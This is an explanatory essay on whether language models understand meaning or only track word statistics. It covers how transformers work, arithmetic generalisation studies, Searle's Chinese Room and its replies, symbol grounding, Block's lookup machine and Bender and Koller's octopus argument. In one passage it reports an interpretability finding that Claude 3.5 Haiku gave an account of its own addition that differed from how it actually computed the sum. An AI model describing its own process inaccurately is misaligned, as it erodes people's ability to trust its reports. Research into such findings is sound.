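# Whether AI models understand meaning or only statistical correlations

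## What the dispute is about and how language models work

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people use them to translate, write software and solve hard mathematical problems. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about what happens when a model produces a sensible sentence. Some think the model has learned at least part of what the words mean. Others think it has learned only which words tend to occur together, and that readers supply the meaning. A well-known label for the sceptical view is "stochastic parrot".

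In the seventeenth century, Descartes thought it inconceivable that a machine could arrange words into a meaningful answer to whatever anyone said in its presence, something he thought the dullest person could do. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) opens its survey of the debate with that remark because language models now appear to do this. Both sides can agree on that appearance. The remaining dispute is partly about facts, but a good deal of it comes from people using "meaning", "statistical" and "understand" in different ways.

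### Form and meaning

Form is the observable side of language, such as marks, sounds and strings of characters. Meaning is what the form conveys, and theories differ over whether that is a link to the world, a speaker's intention or a role in inference. Reference is the relation between a word and the thing in the world it stands for. Reference can't be the whole of meaning, as an example from the logician Gottlob Frege shows. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to the planet Venus, yet someone can understand both phrases and be surprised to learn that they refer to the same object.

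Grounding is whatever connects symbols to things outside the system of symbols. Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describes asking university students for the meaning of the word "red". Somebody answers that it is a colour, which gives only the category. Somebody else brings up wavelengths, which no child needs in order to learn the word. Children learn it from red things. For a word like "democracy", other words do far more of the work. A model trained only on text has met the word "red" a great many times and never a red thing. (Many current models also take in images, so this describes some systems better than others.)

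### From predicting text to answering questions

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of a common tokeniser that cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces the pieces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. A linguist would cut the word elsewhere. The network receives the numbers, and its task is to estimate

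P(token_i | token_1, token_2, …, token_{i−1}),

the probability of each possible token in position i, given all the tokens before it. After "To be or not to", a good model puts most of the probability on "be". To write a text, the system picks a likely token, appends it, and runs the whole computation again on the longer sequence. Multiplying the successive probabilities together gives the probability of an entire passage, so a system that can predict the next token also ranks whole sentences as more or less likely.

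Training sets the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The procedure takes a passage from the training text, compares the network's prediction with the token that came next, and changes the weights slightly so that the network gives that token a higher probability. It repeats this over trillions of words, without anyone writing in rules of grammar or facts about geography.

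Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and updates the vector layer by layer with information from other tokens in the text. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "bat", whose vector might at first carry features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" appeared earlier.

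This stage produces a base model, which continues text plausibly and does little else reliably. It may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of instructions and good responses, then on human ratings of its answers. For so-called reasoning models, they add training on problems, in which the model produces a long run of intermediate tokens before it answers.

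A common sceptical argument is that a language model was built to predict the next token, so predicting tokens is all it does. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy and find two mistakes in it. The argument leaves out post-training, which optimises the model for other things, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Keller and Eisenmann draw a comparison with evolution, whose simple objectives of survival and reproduction led to animals that defend territory and form social bonds. Millière and Buckner's second objection seems stronger than their first, because a post-trained model still computes probabilities for the next token, and post-training changes which tokens are probable. Neither objection shows that any model understands anything, but they remove one bad reason for being sure that it doesn't.

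A commercial product often combines a model with other tools, such as a calculator, web search, a way to run code, or a program that checks answers and sends back the ones that fail. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) describes a system in which the model sends multiplication to outside software and receives the result. The product multiplies correctly even though the model has not learned to multiply. This is not a defect in the product, since people use calculators too, but it means that a correct answer from the product doesn't show that the model can do the task itself.

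### Two things called "statistical"

The older and simpler kind of statistical language model is a table of counts. *Speech and Language Processing*, the standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), gives an example built from 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a restaurant-information system in Berkeley. The word "i" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, so the estimated probability of "want" after "i" is 827/2,533, or about 0.33. Multiplying such estimates gives "I want English food" a probability of 0.000031. The same calculation gives "I want Chinese food" a probability of about 0.00019, six times as high, so even a table of word pairs contains some information about what diners in Berkeley liked to eat.

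The table's weakness is that many of its counts are zero. Jurafsky and Martin chose eight words that go together, and 32 of the 64 cells are still zero. One of the zeros is for "chinese" followed by "to", so without some correction the model would give "I prefer Chinese to Thai" a probability of zero. The problem is worse for longer contexts. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the entire web is too small to supply useful counts for whole sentences, because people keep producing new ones.

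A neural language model is statistical in a different sense, in that its weights come from data and its outputs are probabilities. It is a function that applies the same computation to every input, including texts nobody has written before. The word "statistical" describes where this function came from but reveals almost nothing about what the function computes.

Addition shows the difference between storing answers and applying a rule. There are 900 whole numbers from 100 to 999, so there are 900 × 900 = 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers. A table with 810,000 rows can list the correct sum for every pair. The rule children learn at school gives the same sums and fits on an index card. Someone who saw only the answers to three-digit problems could not tell which method produced them. But the table has no entries for four-digit problems, and adding every pair of four-digit numbers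 would take another 81 million rows, while the rule works without any change.

A language model may add numbers by a different method from the one it gives when asked to explain its answer. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), published by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. One path in the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its reply described the standard school method of carrying the one. Anthropic warns that its research method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short inputs, so this account may be incomplete.

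In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) gave several small models further training on addition, typically with 50,000 problems each. One of them, Llama-3.2-1B, trained on numbers of up to 15 digits and then solved 94.4% of new problems in the same range. There are around 10^30 such problems, so stored answers cannot explain the score. But the model got only 0.1% right with numbers one or two digits longer, and none with numbers three or four digits longer, so the function it had learned was not addition either.

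It is unclear how far that result generalises. The models were small and produced the sum in one go, and a different way of marking digit positions raised the accuracy of another of them, Qwen3-0.6B, from zero to 34% on numbers three or four digits longer than those in its training range. The paper acknowledges that longer numbers test both the handling of long numerals and the procedure of adding. Still, other evidence suggests that learned arithmetic can keep traces of its training data. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* notes that models' accuracy on sums correlates with how often the numbers involved appear in the training text, a pattern that a clean implementation of the rule would not show. By contrast, *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) followed a model through training and concluded that training to predict tokens can organise its internal activity into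 something that functionally resembles a computation procedure.

Barman and colleagues also draw a philosophical lesson from Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. Their sums so far fit addition, but they fit "quus" equally well, where x quus y equals x + y if both numbers are below 57, and equals 5 otherwise. No finite record of sums can show which function the person is using, so no finite test can prove that a model has learned the rule.

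Kripke made this argument about people, which makes it hard to use against machines in particular. His own answer was that a community settles what counts as following a rule correctly through its practice of correcting people. Barman and colleagues reply that a speaker remains subject to that correction, while a model being tested only faces a fixed list of questions. That seems right about benchmarks, but less clearly right about a chatbot whose developer keeps retraining it on human feedback.

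### Senses of "understand"

Suppose two programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of real measurements. The other computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. The formula leaves out air resistance, so it scores 76% on a test where the table scores 83%. Which program understands falling objects better? *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) uses this invented example to show that two scientists can accept every fact about a system and still disagree. The review sorts the possible answers into two core accounts and two further requirements that could be added to either.

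On an ability-based account, understanding is reliably doing the right thing across a suitable range of cases. The table does better than the formula if only the test score counts, but only the formula gives an answer for a time that isn't in the table. This is why people who hold this account care so much about performance on new cases. On a model-based account, understanding is having an internal model that preserves the structure of the subject. The formula does better on this account without any further testing, because it contains the relation between time and distance, while the table contains only instances of it.

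The first added requirement is that a system's states must have come about through a suitable connection with the thing they are supposed to be about. Chen and colleagues imagine an image classifier that outputs "class 949". This output is about strawberries because the classifier learned from pictures of strawberries, and the people who labelled them had strawberries in mind. The second requirement is conscious experience. Their example is a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The daughter can define the word, but her mother means that she hasn't felt love.

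A system can satisfy some of the four accounts of understanding and fail others, even for a single sentence such as "This strawberry is sweeter than that one." A text-only system could translate the sentence, infer that the other strawberry is less sweet, and answer any reasonable question about it, which would meet the standard of reliable use. It would satisfy a model-based account only if it did this using an internal ordering of the two fruits, rather than a patchwork of word associations that happens to give the same answers. Its word "strawberry" is linked to actual strawberries through the people who wrote its training text. Some philosophers consider that link sufficient, while others require direct contact or a speaker's intention. The system also has no fruit in front of it for "this" and "that" to pick out. If understanding "sweeter" requires having tasted something, a system without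 experience doesn't understand the word, however well it meets the other standards.

Chen and colleagues don't say which account is correct, and they allow that several may be legitimate for different purposes. They do insist that anyone making a claim about understanding specify which system it is about. "Language models understand English" could refer to the whole class of models, one trained model, that model with access to tools, or the model and its human user combined. They also distinguish what constitutes understanding from evidence of it. Good performance on a test could itself constitute understanding on an ability-based account, but on a model-based account it is only evidence, which is sometimes misleading.

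### Three kinds of evidence

Researchers have three main ways of finding out what a model does: behavioural tests, probes and interventions. Behavioural tests give the model questions and score its answers. They are easy to run and bear directly on whether a model can be relied on, but a right answer doesn't show how the model reached it. When Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B an explicit step-by-step rule for adding five-digit numbers, it got 90 of 100 sums right but carried out the rule correctly in only 24 of them. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a given fact from a model's internal activity. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) used probes on a small model doing three-digit addition. The probes could read off the first digit of the correct sum more than 90% of the time, on a set of problems half of which the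 model answered wrongly. A fact can be present inside a model without affecting what it writes, so researchers also use interventions, in which they change the internal activity and see whether the output changes as predicted. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, Anthropic found internal activity corresponding to Texas. Replacing it with the activity for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. If the model had only stored "Austin" as the reply to that question, there would have been no Texas step to replace.

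## Searle's Chinese Room and the problem of grounding symbols

Anthropic's experiment found a step inside Claude that works as if it stood for Texas. In the philosopher John Searle's view, no such finding could show that a computer understands anything, because a program only ever manipulates symbols by rule. Searle argued for this in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) with the Chinese Room, the best-known thought experiment in the philosophy of AI.

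Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer no, even though this isn't stated in the story, because it had stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Searle used the term "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands such a story, and that its program explains how people understand it. He had no objection to "weak AI", which uses computers only as tools for studying the mind.

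### The argument in three premises

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese writing, and an English rulebook that identifies symbols only by their shape tells him which ones to pass back. Unknown to him, the sheets contain a story and questions about it, and the symbols he returns are answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also gets stories and questions in English, and to an outsider he answers equally well in both languages, but he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. A computer following the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand the Chinese either.

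Searle (1990), in *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, reduced the argument to three premises:

1. Programs are formal. Their rules operate on symbols without regard to what the symbols stand for.
2. Minds have contents. A thought about an election is about that election.
3. Form is neither the same thing as content nor enough to produce it.

It follows that running a program is not enough to have a mind. The content Searle means is intentionality, the property of being directed at objects or states of affairs. A belief that it is raining has this property, unlike a vague anxiety. The room supports the third premise, which the argument depends on most.

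Searle's conclusion is narrower than its reputation suggests, since he denies only that running a program is sufficient for thought. He thinks that machines can think, because brains are machines, and he leaves open whether Martians or artificial systems with a different chemistry could think too. In his view, anything that thinks must also have the causal powers that let a brain produce thought. He compares these powers to photosynthesis and lactation but doesn't say what they are. A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and he sees no reason why a simulation of understanding should understand. The comparison is weaker for arithmetic, because a simulated calculator gives real sums. Searle replies that they are sums only for the user, since the computer that prints "4" doesn't know that "4" means 4.

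### Why no new ability can refute Searle

Searle assumes from the start that the machine behaves perfectly. For him, a program that wrote better Chinese poetry than anyone alive would still be a room with a better rulebook. Better systems therefore don't threaten his argument the way they threaten claims that computers will never manage some task.

The drawback of Searle's argument is that it gives no reason to expect a language model to fail at any task, so a model's mistakes and successes aren't evidence for or against it. The argument also doesn't help someone decide whether to rely on a model's translation of a contract, because the understanding that Searle says is missing would not change the translation.

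### The replies and what they attack

The systems reply is that the man is only one part of the system, along with the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, so his failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that the whole system fails to understand it. This challenges the support for premise 3. Searle responds that if the man memorised everything and worked outdoors, he would contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

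That doesn't quite follow, because a system running inside another can be in a state that its host is not in. A laptop can run an old games console as a program, and the console can crash while the laptop carries on. Searle has a second answer for people who say that the man now contains two subsystems, one for each language. He says the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He also objects that if the right inputs, outputs and program were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand something too, because digestion can be described as information processing. But whether the Chinese subsystem knows only about squiggles is the question in dispute, so Searle seems to assume his conclusion, which is what he accuses the systems reply of doing.

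The man's point of view may also be a poor guide to whether the system understands. A model that uses a trillion weights for each token needs about two trillion arithmetic operations to produce one. At one operation a second, the man would need more than 60,000 years to produce a single token, and it isn't obvious what he would notice about the conversation. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block reports a related objection that the philosopher William Lycan made about a robot controlled by a crowd of little people. Someone shrunk to the size of a molecule and placed inside a human brain would see molecules bouncing about, and might find it absurd that this amounted to anyone's experience.

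The brain-simulator reply is an objection directly to premise 3. Suppose a program reproduces every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story. Denying that the program understands the story would then seem to require denying that the speaker does. Searle responds by replacing the computer with a network of water pipes, in which the man opens and closes valves that correspond to synapses. The system produces the right answers, but Searle argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He concludes that the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not their power to produce thought. Anyone who thinks the pattern is what matters in a brain will say that the pipes do understand, however odd that sounds, and the example gives them no reason to change their mind.

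In 1990 Paul and Patricia Churchland made a version of this reply that applies directly to language models, because it was about neural networks. They compared Searle to someone who shakes a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't be electromagnetic. They suggested that content might likewise be made of form in a way science has yet to work out. Searle answered that electromagnetic radiation has physical effects, while symbols considered only as symbols have none beyond triggering the program's next step. To address networks, he imagined a "Chinese gym", a hall full of English speakers who each do the job of a few nodes. None of them understands Chinese, and one man doing the steps in order could compute the same thing. So if Searle's argument works at all, it applies to a transformer as well as to Schank's program.

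Searle added that the symbols have no meaning of their own, because a bored man in the room could decide to read them as chess moves. But a long, sensible Chinese conversation seems unlikely to also decode as a legal game of chess under any simple scheme, which weakens the argument. Even if only one interpretation fitted, Searle could still ask what makes it the system's interpretation and not just ours.

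The robot reply accepts premise 3 for symbols on their own, but adds causal links between the symbols and the things they stand for by putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle first points out that this gives up strong AI, since it admits that manipulating symbols isn't enough. He then puts the room inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera and some of those the man sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know that, and to him they are still squiggles. This answer relies on what the man knows, as Searle's answer to the systems reply did, so anyone who rejected that answer will reject this one too.

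According to the other-minds reply, we credit other people with understanding because of how they behave, so we should do the same for a machine that behaves as they do. This reply disputes none of Searle's premises. Searle answers that he is asking what we attribute to people, not how we know that they have it. He concedes that we would find it irresistible to attribute a mind to a robot that behaved just like a person, until we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. But a complete neuroscience might account for human behaviour without reference to meaning, and nobody would then stop believing that people understand each other. To justify treating the robot differently, Searle has to appeal to the biology that people share.

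(It is also possible to deny premise 2, by saying that brains contain only symbol manipulation and that "contents" are a prescientific illusion. Searle takes the existence of contents to be obvious, and most of his opponents agree with him about that.)

### The dictionary that defines words only by other words

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad accepted Searle's conclusion about pure symbol systems and asked what could be added to them. The symbol grounding problem is how symbols could have meaning for the system itself, rather than only for the people who read them. Harnad compares it to learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese, so that each definition leads to more unknown words, without end. This is hard but perhaps possible for someone who already speaks a language, since people have deciphered ancient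 scripts using what they knew about other languages and the world. Harnad thinks it would be impossible for someone learning a first language, and that a purely symbolic program is in much the same position.

Harnad argues that attaching a camera to a finished symbol system would not be enough, because picking out the things that words refer to is most of the problem. He proposes building up from the senses in three layers. The first consists of iconic representations, which are internal copies of what reaches the senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina. These allow a system to judge how alike two horses look. The second consists of categorical representations, which keep only the features that reliably separate horses from mules, donkeys and everything else one might confuse with them. A name such as "horse" attaches to that set of features.

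In the third, symbolic layer, the system combines grounded names into descriptions. If it can recognise horses and stripes, it can learn that "zebra" = "horse" & "stripes" and identify a zebra the first time it sees one. The new word inherits its grounding from the old ones, and in principle the rest of a language could be grounded in the same way. Harnad proposed using neural networks to learn the features in the second layer. His test of the whole system was whether it could discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. Passing would not guarantee that the words mean anything to it subjectively, but he thought no stronger test was possible.

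Language models only partly fit this plan. They are neural networks, which Harnad wanted to use to connect names to the world, but a text-only model receives only the names. The dictionary comparison may be too harsh, since the training text also includes stories, arguments, measurements and records of what people did next. The octopus thought experiment of 2020, in which an octopus learns only from messages it intercepts, is about whether such text could be enough for understanding.

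Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it, by using text that people have already grounded. They describe two routes from a person's question h to statements about the world. One leads through reliable texts to P_human(h), the set of propositions that an ideally competent reader could draw from them. The other leads through a model to P_AI(h), the propositions that a person reads into its output. An answer is free of hallucination when

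P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

that is, when everything the model's answer conveys is something the reader could have got from the texts. People also have a direct link to the world through experience, and the model's route has no such link.

This is a useful definition of hallucination but a weaker argument about grounding. Floridi and colleagues leave the link out when they set up the diagram, so the diagram can't prove that it is missing. They also define the training content as text, which excludes models that learn from images. And some theories of reference count a connection through other people's words as a real connection. If those theories are right, using text that others have grounded is one way to solve the problem.

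### A machine that looks everything up

Searle's rulebook could contain any program, but Block considers a particular one to test the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. In his example, a huge team writes down every possible typed conversation of an hour or less in which one party's replies are all sensible. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the person's second sentence, it searches for conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. The machine would converse as well as its programmers could, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

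How big would the table be? With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000 choices for each position, so the number of possible strings of 20 words is

10,000^20 = (10^4)^20 = 10^80,

which is about the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all these strings are nonsense, so the table could leave them out. Block starts from an estimate of 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense. A conversation of 100 such sentences then has (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible forms.

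A language model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits, which is less than one bit for each of Block's 10^15 sensible sentences. The model can store some passages word for word, but it can't be a table of conversations.

That excludes only the most extreme form of the sceptical view. A small program can also use tricks to appear to understand. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, from the 1960s, imitated a psychiatrist by spotting words such as "father" and replying with stock questions. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block suggests that a limited table combined with such tricks might do as well as most people in a conversation test. The size of a language model doesn't rule out that it uses a far more elaborate mixture of the two.

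Block accepts that his machine may be physically impossible, but he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so he only needs a machine that we can coherently describe. If the table and a person would give equally sensible answers to every question, and only the person is intelligent, then intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its answers. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. But as Block describes the machine, an hour of questions would reveal nothing wrong with its answers, so the fault would have to lie in some other feature of its behaviour. In practice, his example is less of a threat to behavioural tests than it seems, because nobody could build a pure lookup table large enough to give good answers to a wide range of new questions. Such answers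 are therefore strong evidence that a system isn't one.

Unlike Searle, Block thinks that some systems made of people shuffling symbols would be intelligent, provided that the causal relations among their internal states mirrored those among ours. If Block is right, researchers can learn something about understanding by looking inside a model, whereas if Searle is right, they will find only more rules for manipulating symbols.

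### Whether understanding requires consciousness

Searle's opponents often suspect that the man in the room is missing an experience, the feeling of knowing what the symbols mean, and Searle later said something close to this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, he distinguishes the "intrinsic" intentionality of a mind from the meaning that readers give to a sentence on paper, and identifies the intrinsic kind with conscious intentionality. In 1992 he wrote that the mind consists of subjective experiences "right down to the ground".

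A person in dreamless sleep still understands English, so if understanding depends on consciousness, it can't depend on being conscious at every moment. Searle allows for unconscious mental states as long as they could become conscious. On his view, whether language models understand still depends on whether they could be conscious, and there is no agreed test for that.

*Understanding without Consciousness* (Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, 2026) separates the structure of meaning from conscious access to it. Once mathematicians had defined the concept of a group, for example, its properties and relations followed, whether or not anyone had yet thought about them. The paper argues that a system can work with such structure and respond to it without experiencing anything. It holds that language models do this, and that doing so is a real but non-conscious kind of understanding.

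The group example supports the first half of this better than the second. It shows that meaning can extend beyond what anyone is currently conscious of. But a printed algebra textbook also contains the structure of groups and understands nothing, so the argument depends on the claim that models respond to meaning, which needs evidence about models. The distinction is still helpful because it explains how someone could agree that a model has no experiences and still ask whether it understands. The answer could also vary with the word, since experience seems far more important for "love" than for "group".

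Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi agree with Searle that the original room doesn't understand Chinese, but they think this is because its rulebook is too primitive to model the relations among meanings. Searle would not accept this as agreement, because he allowed the room to run any program.

### Do language models undermine the argument?

Searle said that computers have syntax but no semantics. The computer scientist Pat Hayes once defined cognitive science as the ongoing project of refuting Searle, and Robert Wright declares in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* that language models have completed it. Wright replies to Searle that a language model places each word in a space with thousands of dimensions, where "shoe" is nearer to "boot" than to "tree". He illustrates this with a toy map of animals by deadliness and speed, in which a rattlesnake is at (8, 3) and a tiger at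 (10, 10). He answers the objection that such a map relates words only to one another by saying that newer models also process images. Someone can point a phone at an apple, and the model will name it and suggest desserts.

Neither point undermines Searle's argument as he stated it. The rulebook could include the whole map, and the man could multiply the coordinates without learning that they were about animals. Adding a camera repeats the robot reply, and Searle's answer to that is no stronger or weaker than it was in 1980. Wright's conclusion comes from his proposed definition, which counts a system as understanding if it processes information in ways functionally comparable to those that matter for understanding in the brain. That definition is reasonable, but it amounts to denying premise 3, which someone could have done before any language model existed.

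Wright also claims that Searle's 1980 paper never mentions consciousness, and that Searle later changed his argument without noticing. Searle does mention consciousness in the paper, remarking that other kinds of chemistry might produce it, but Wright is right that none of the stated premises refers to it.

Language models do make premise 3 feel less natural. It is harder to agree that rules for swapping squiggles contain no meaning when the rules include a detailed map of how the things that words stand for resemble and differ from one another. Language models also complicate Searle's explanation of why computers seem to understand, which was that all the meaning is in the minds of their programmers and users. The engineers who train a model that answers in Chinese need not know any Chinese, and they don't write its rules. If the meaning comes from people, much of it must come from those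 who wrote the training text.

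## The argument that meaning cannot be learned from text alone

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on text can't learn what the people who wrote the text meant. They wrote the paper, whose title refers to natural language understanding, because researchers and journalists had begun to describe language models such as BERT and GPT-2 as understanding what they read.

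### Expressions, intents and standing meanings

Bender and Koller start from what people use language for. Someone who speaks wants to pass on information, ask for something or just be sociable, and Bender and Koller call this purpose the communicative intent. If E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents, then meaning is the relation

M ⊆ E × I,

the set of all pairs (e, i) such that people can use the expression e to convey the intent i. To understand is to recover i from e. One expression can belong to many pairs. "It's cold in here" might be a complaint about the heating or a request to shut the window, so even a listener who knew the whole of M would need to know something about the situation.

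What stays the same on every occasion is the expression's standing meaning. For "It's cold in here", this is roughly that the temperature where the speaker is is low. If S is the set of standing meanings, a language such as English supplies a second relation,

C ⊆ E × S.

A speaker with an intent i chooses an expression e whose standing meaning s suits that intent. The listener works out s from e and then guesses i from s, which can take some effort. In an example Bender and Koller borrow from the psychologist Herbert Clark, a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", and the listener has to think of a hand tucked inside a coat.

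Intents and standing meanings both connect language to something outside it, though not necessarily something physical. People also talk about bank accounts, computer files and imaginary situations, so the argument doesn't require a machine to have a body. But a collection of text contains only expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that it doesn't carry enough signal to learn either M or C.

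They expected readers to object that this isn't what "meaning" means. They reply that they made the definition as general as they could, and that a definition with no link to anything outside language would leave out what language is for. That choice is reasonable, but it limits the conclusion. If a word's meaning lies in its connections to other words, the argument gives no reason to think a model can't learn it.

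### The octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate desert islands and type messages to each other through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

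At first A notices nothing. The islanders mostly exchange small talk about their day, so O only has to write coherent messages like those B used to write. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it recalls that B used to answer similar messages about nails and mangoes with praise, so it replies, "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be happy with this. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and asks B how to make a weapon out of them. O has no idea what she is talking about. Bender and Koller say that A would now discover the deception, if she survived long enough.

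Bender and Koller argue that the catapult reply works only because A is an active listener. People who write English usually mean something by it, so she finds a meaning in the words and assumes B intended it. Bender and Koller also gave GPT-2 the bear prompt, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" When they rewrote the prompt so that a survivalist was about to give advice, one of the continuations recommended punching the bear and running to the store. They concluded that GPT-2 had learned which activities tend to appear in text alongside bears and sticks, but not what any of the words meant.

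### A principle and a prediction

Bender and Koller argue that, in principle, text contains no signal from which to learn M or C. They separately predict that a system trained only on text would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". Searle made no such prediction, since he assumed the answers from his Chinese room would be perfect.

In *To Dissect an Octopus*, a long analysis of the debate, the AI researcher Julian Michael (2020) explains that the bear story only illustrates the principle that meaning cannot be learned from text alone. O's failure is supposed to follow from that principle. Many readers took the story for the test itself, which Michael thinks gets the argument backwards. He quotes a message that Bender wrote during the conference where the paper appeared, in which she said the point was what was missing from O's input, not whether O could fool A.

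The principle that meaning cannot be learned from text alone could be true even if the prediction that the octopus will fail is false. An octopus that never learned what a coconut is might still write exactly what B would have written. The octopus could also fail for reasons unrelated to meaning. Many fluent English speakers have no useful suggestions about catapults or bears, and nobody infers that they didn't understand the question. A stranger who took over B's end of the cable might understand every word and still give himself away by not knowing whether it was day or night on the island.

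### Learning what the text never shows

A little probability makes the principle more exact, although Bender and Koller don't put it this way. The probability of coming across an expression e is

P(e) = Σ_i P(i) P(e | i),

where P(i) is how often people have the intent i and P(e | i) is how often they express it with e. Text gives evidence only about the left-hand side. Now imagine a world in which mangoes and coconuts have changed places, so that people crack mangoes open with rocks, and in which the words "mango" and "coconut" have changed places too. Everything that people write in that world is letter for letter the same as in ours. No quantity of text could tell O which of the two worlds it came from.

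That supports Bender and Koller's argument, but it also suggests that O is missing very little. A single fact about mangoes from outside the text, such as how one feels in the hand, would be enough to rule out the other world.

Michael develops this into the objection that programs often learn about things that never appear in their data. Suppose someone records only how many people carry umbrellas each day. From a long enough record, a program can work out that there are two kinds of day, that each kind tends to come in runs, and how often one follows the other. It can't work out from the record that people call one kind "rainy", but a single labelled day would supply that. Michael suggests measuring what the program learned at each stage in bits, and by that measure nearly all the learning came before the label.

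To apply the same count to words, suppose that O has worked out how 10,000 word meanings relate to one another, can recognise 10,000 kinds of thing, and lacks only the pairing between the two lists. There are 10,000! possible pairings, so picking out the right one takes log₂(10,000!) ≈ 118,000 bits, or about 15 kilobytes. Learning to recognise the 10,000 kinds of thing in the first place would take far more information than that, but the pairing itself is tiny next to a large model's training text, which runs to terabytes.

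In Michael's own example, O has learned from the cable where every colour word falls between light and dark, warm and cool, and saturated and washed out, but it doesn't know what those six words mean. It follows the cable ashore and asks A to show it what they mean. Once A has shown it, O can use "lavender" correctly, although nobody has ever shown it anything lavender. Michael says O learned the word partly under water and partly on land. Bender conceded something close to this at the conference, writing that a toehold combined with the structure in language could in principle take a learner "a long ways".

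If that is right, the claim that meaning cannot be learned from form alone is true of the complete link between words and things, but misleading about how much text can contribute. Michael also notes that every learning system has some built-in assumptions, for example that texts tend to follow the order of events. Such assumptions might provide part of the starting point a learner needs. Bender and Koller could reply that a learner with useful assumptions about the world isn't learning from form alone, but it is hard to think of a learner that would be by that standard.

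Another objection is that people know a great deal about things they have never encountered. In *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, Gomes and Shyam (2024) argue that existing knowledge can serve as evidence for further knowledge, and that people have spent centuries storing knowledge in texts. A human reader who has never seen a bear can learn about bears from a book, but already understands most of the words in it. O begins without understanding any words, so Gomes and Shyam still need to explain how it comes to understand the first ones.

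### Would anyone catch the octopus?

O only has to produce text, so the prediction also requires Bender and Koller to assume that nobody can keep producing the right text about new situations without having learned M. They argue that people constantly find new things to say, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This rules out a machine like Block's, which looks everything up, but not a system that generalises, as the rule for addition does. Bender and Koller don't show that such a system couldn't work for conversation.

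Michael reads them more charitably, as saying that grasping meaning is what would allow O to generalise correctly rather than just repeat what it has seen. He adds a reason to doubt that O could do this. O can watch but can't experiment, so it may learn regularities that hold only while life on the islands goes on as usual, and these may fail when a bear arrives.

The GPT-2 results are weak evidence either way. GPT-2 was a base model trained to continue web pages, and Michael objects that a helpful answer is often not the most likely continuation. He gives another example from Allyson Ettinger's tests of BERT. When BERT had to fill the gap in "A robin is not a ___", its top two predictions were "robin" and "bird". BERT may have been unable to process "not". But people rarely write down obvious truths about what robins aren't, so a model could also do badly on this test even if it had learned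 that robins are birds.

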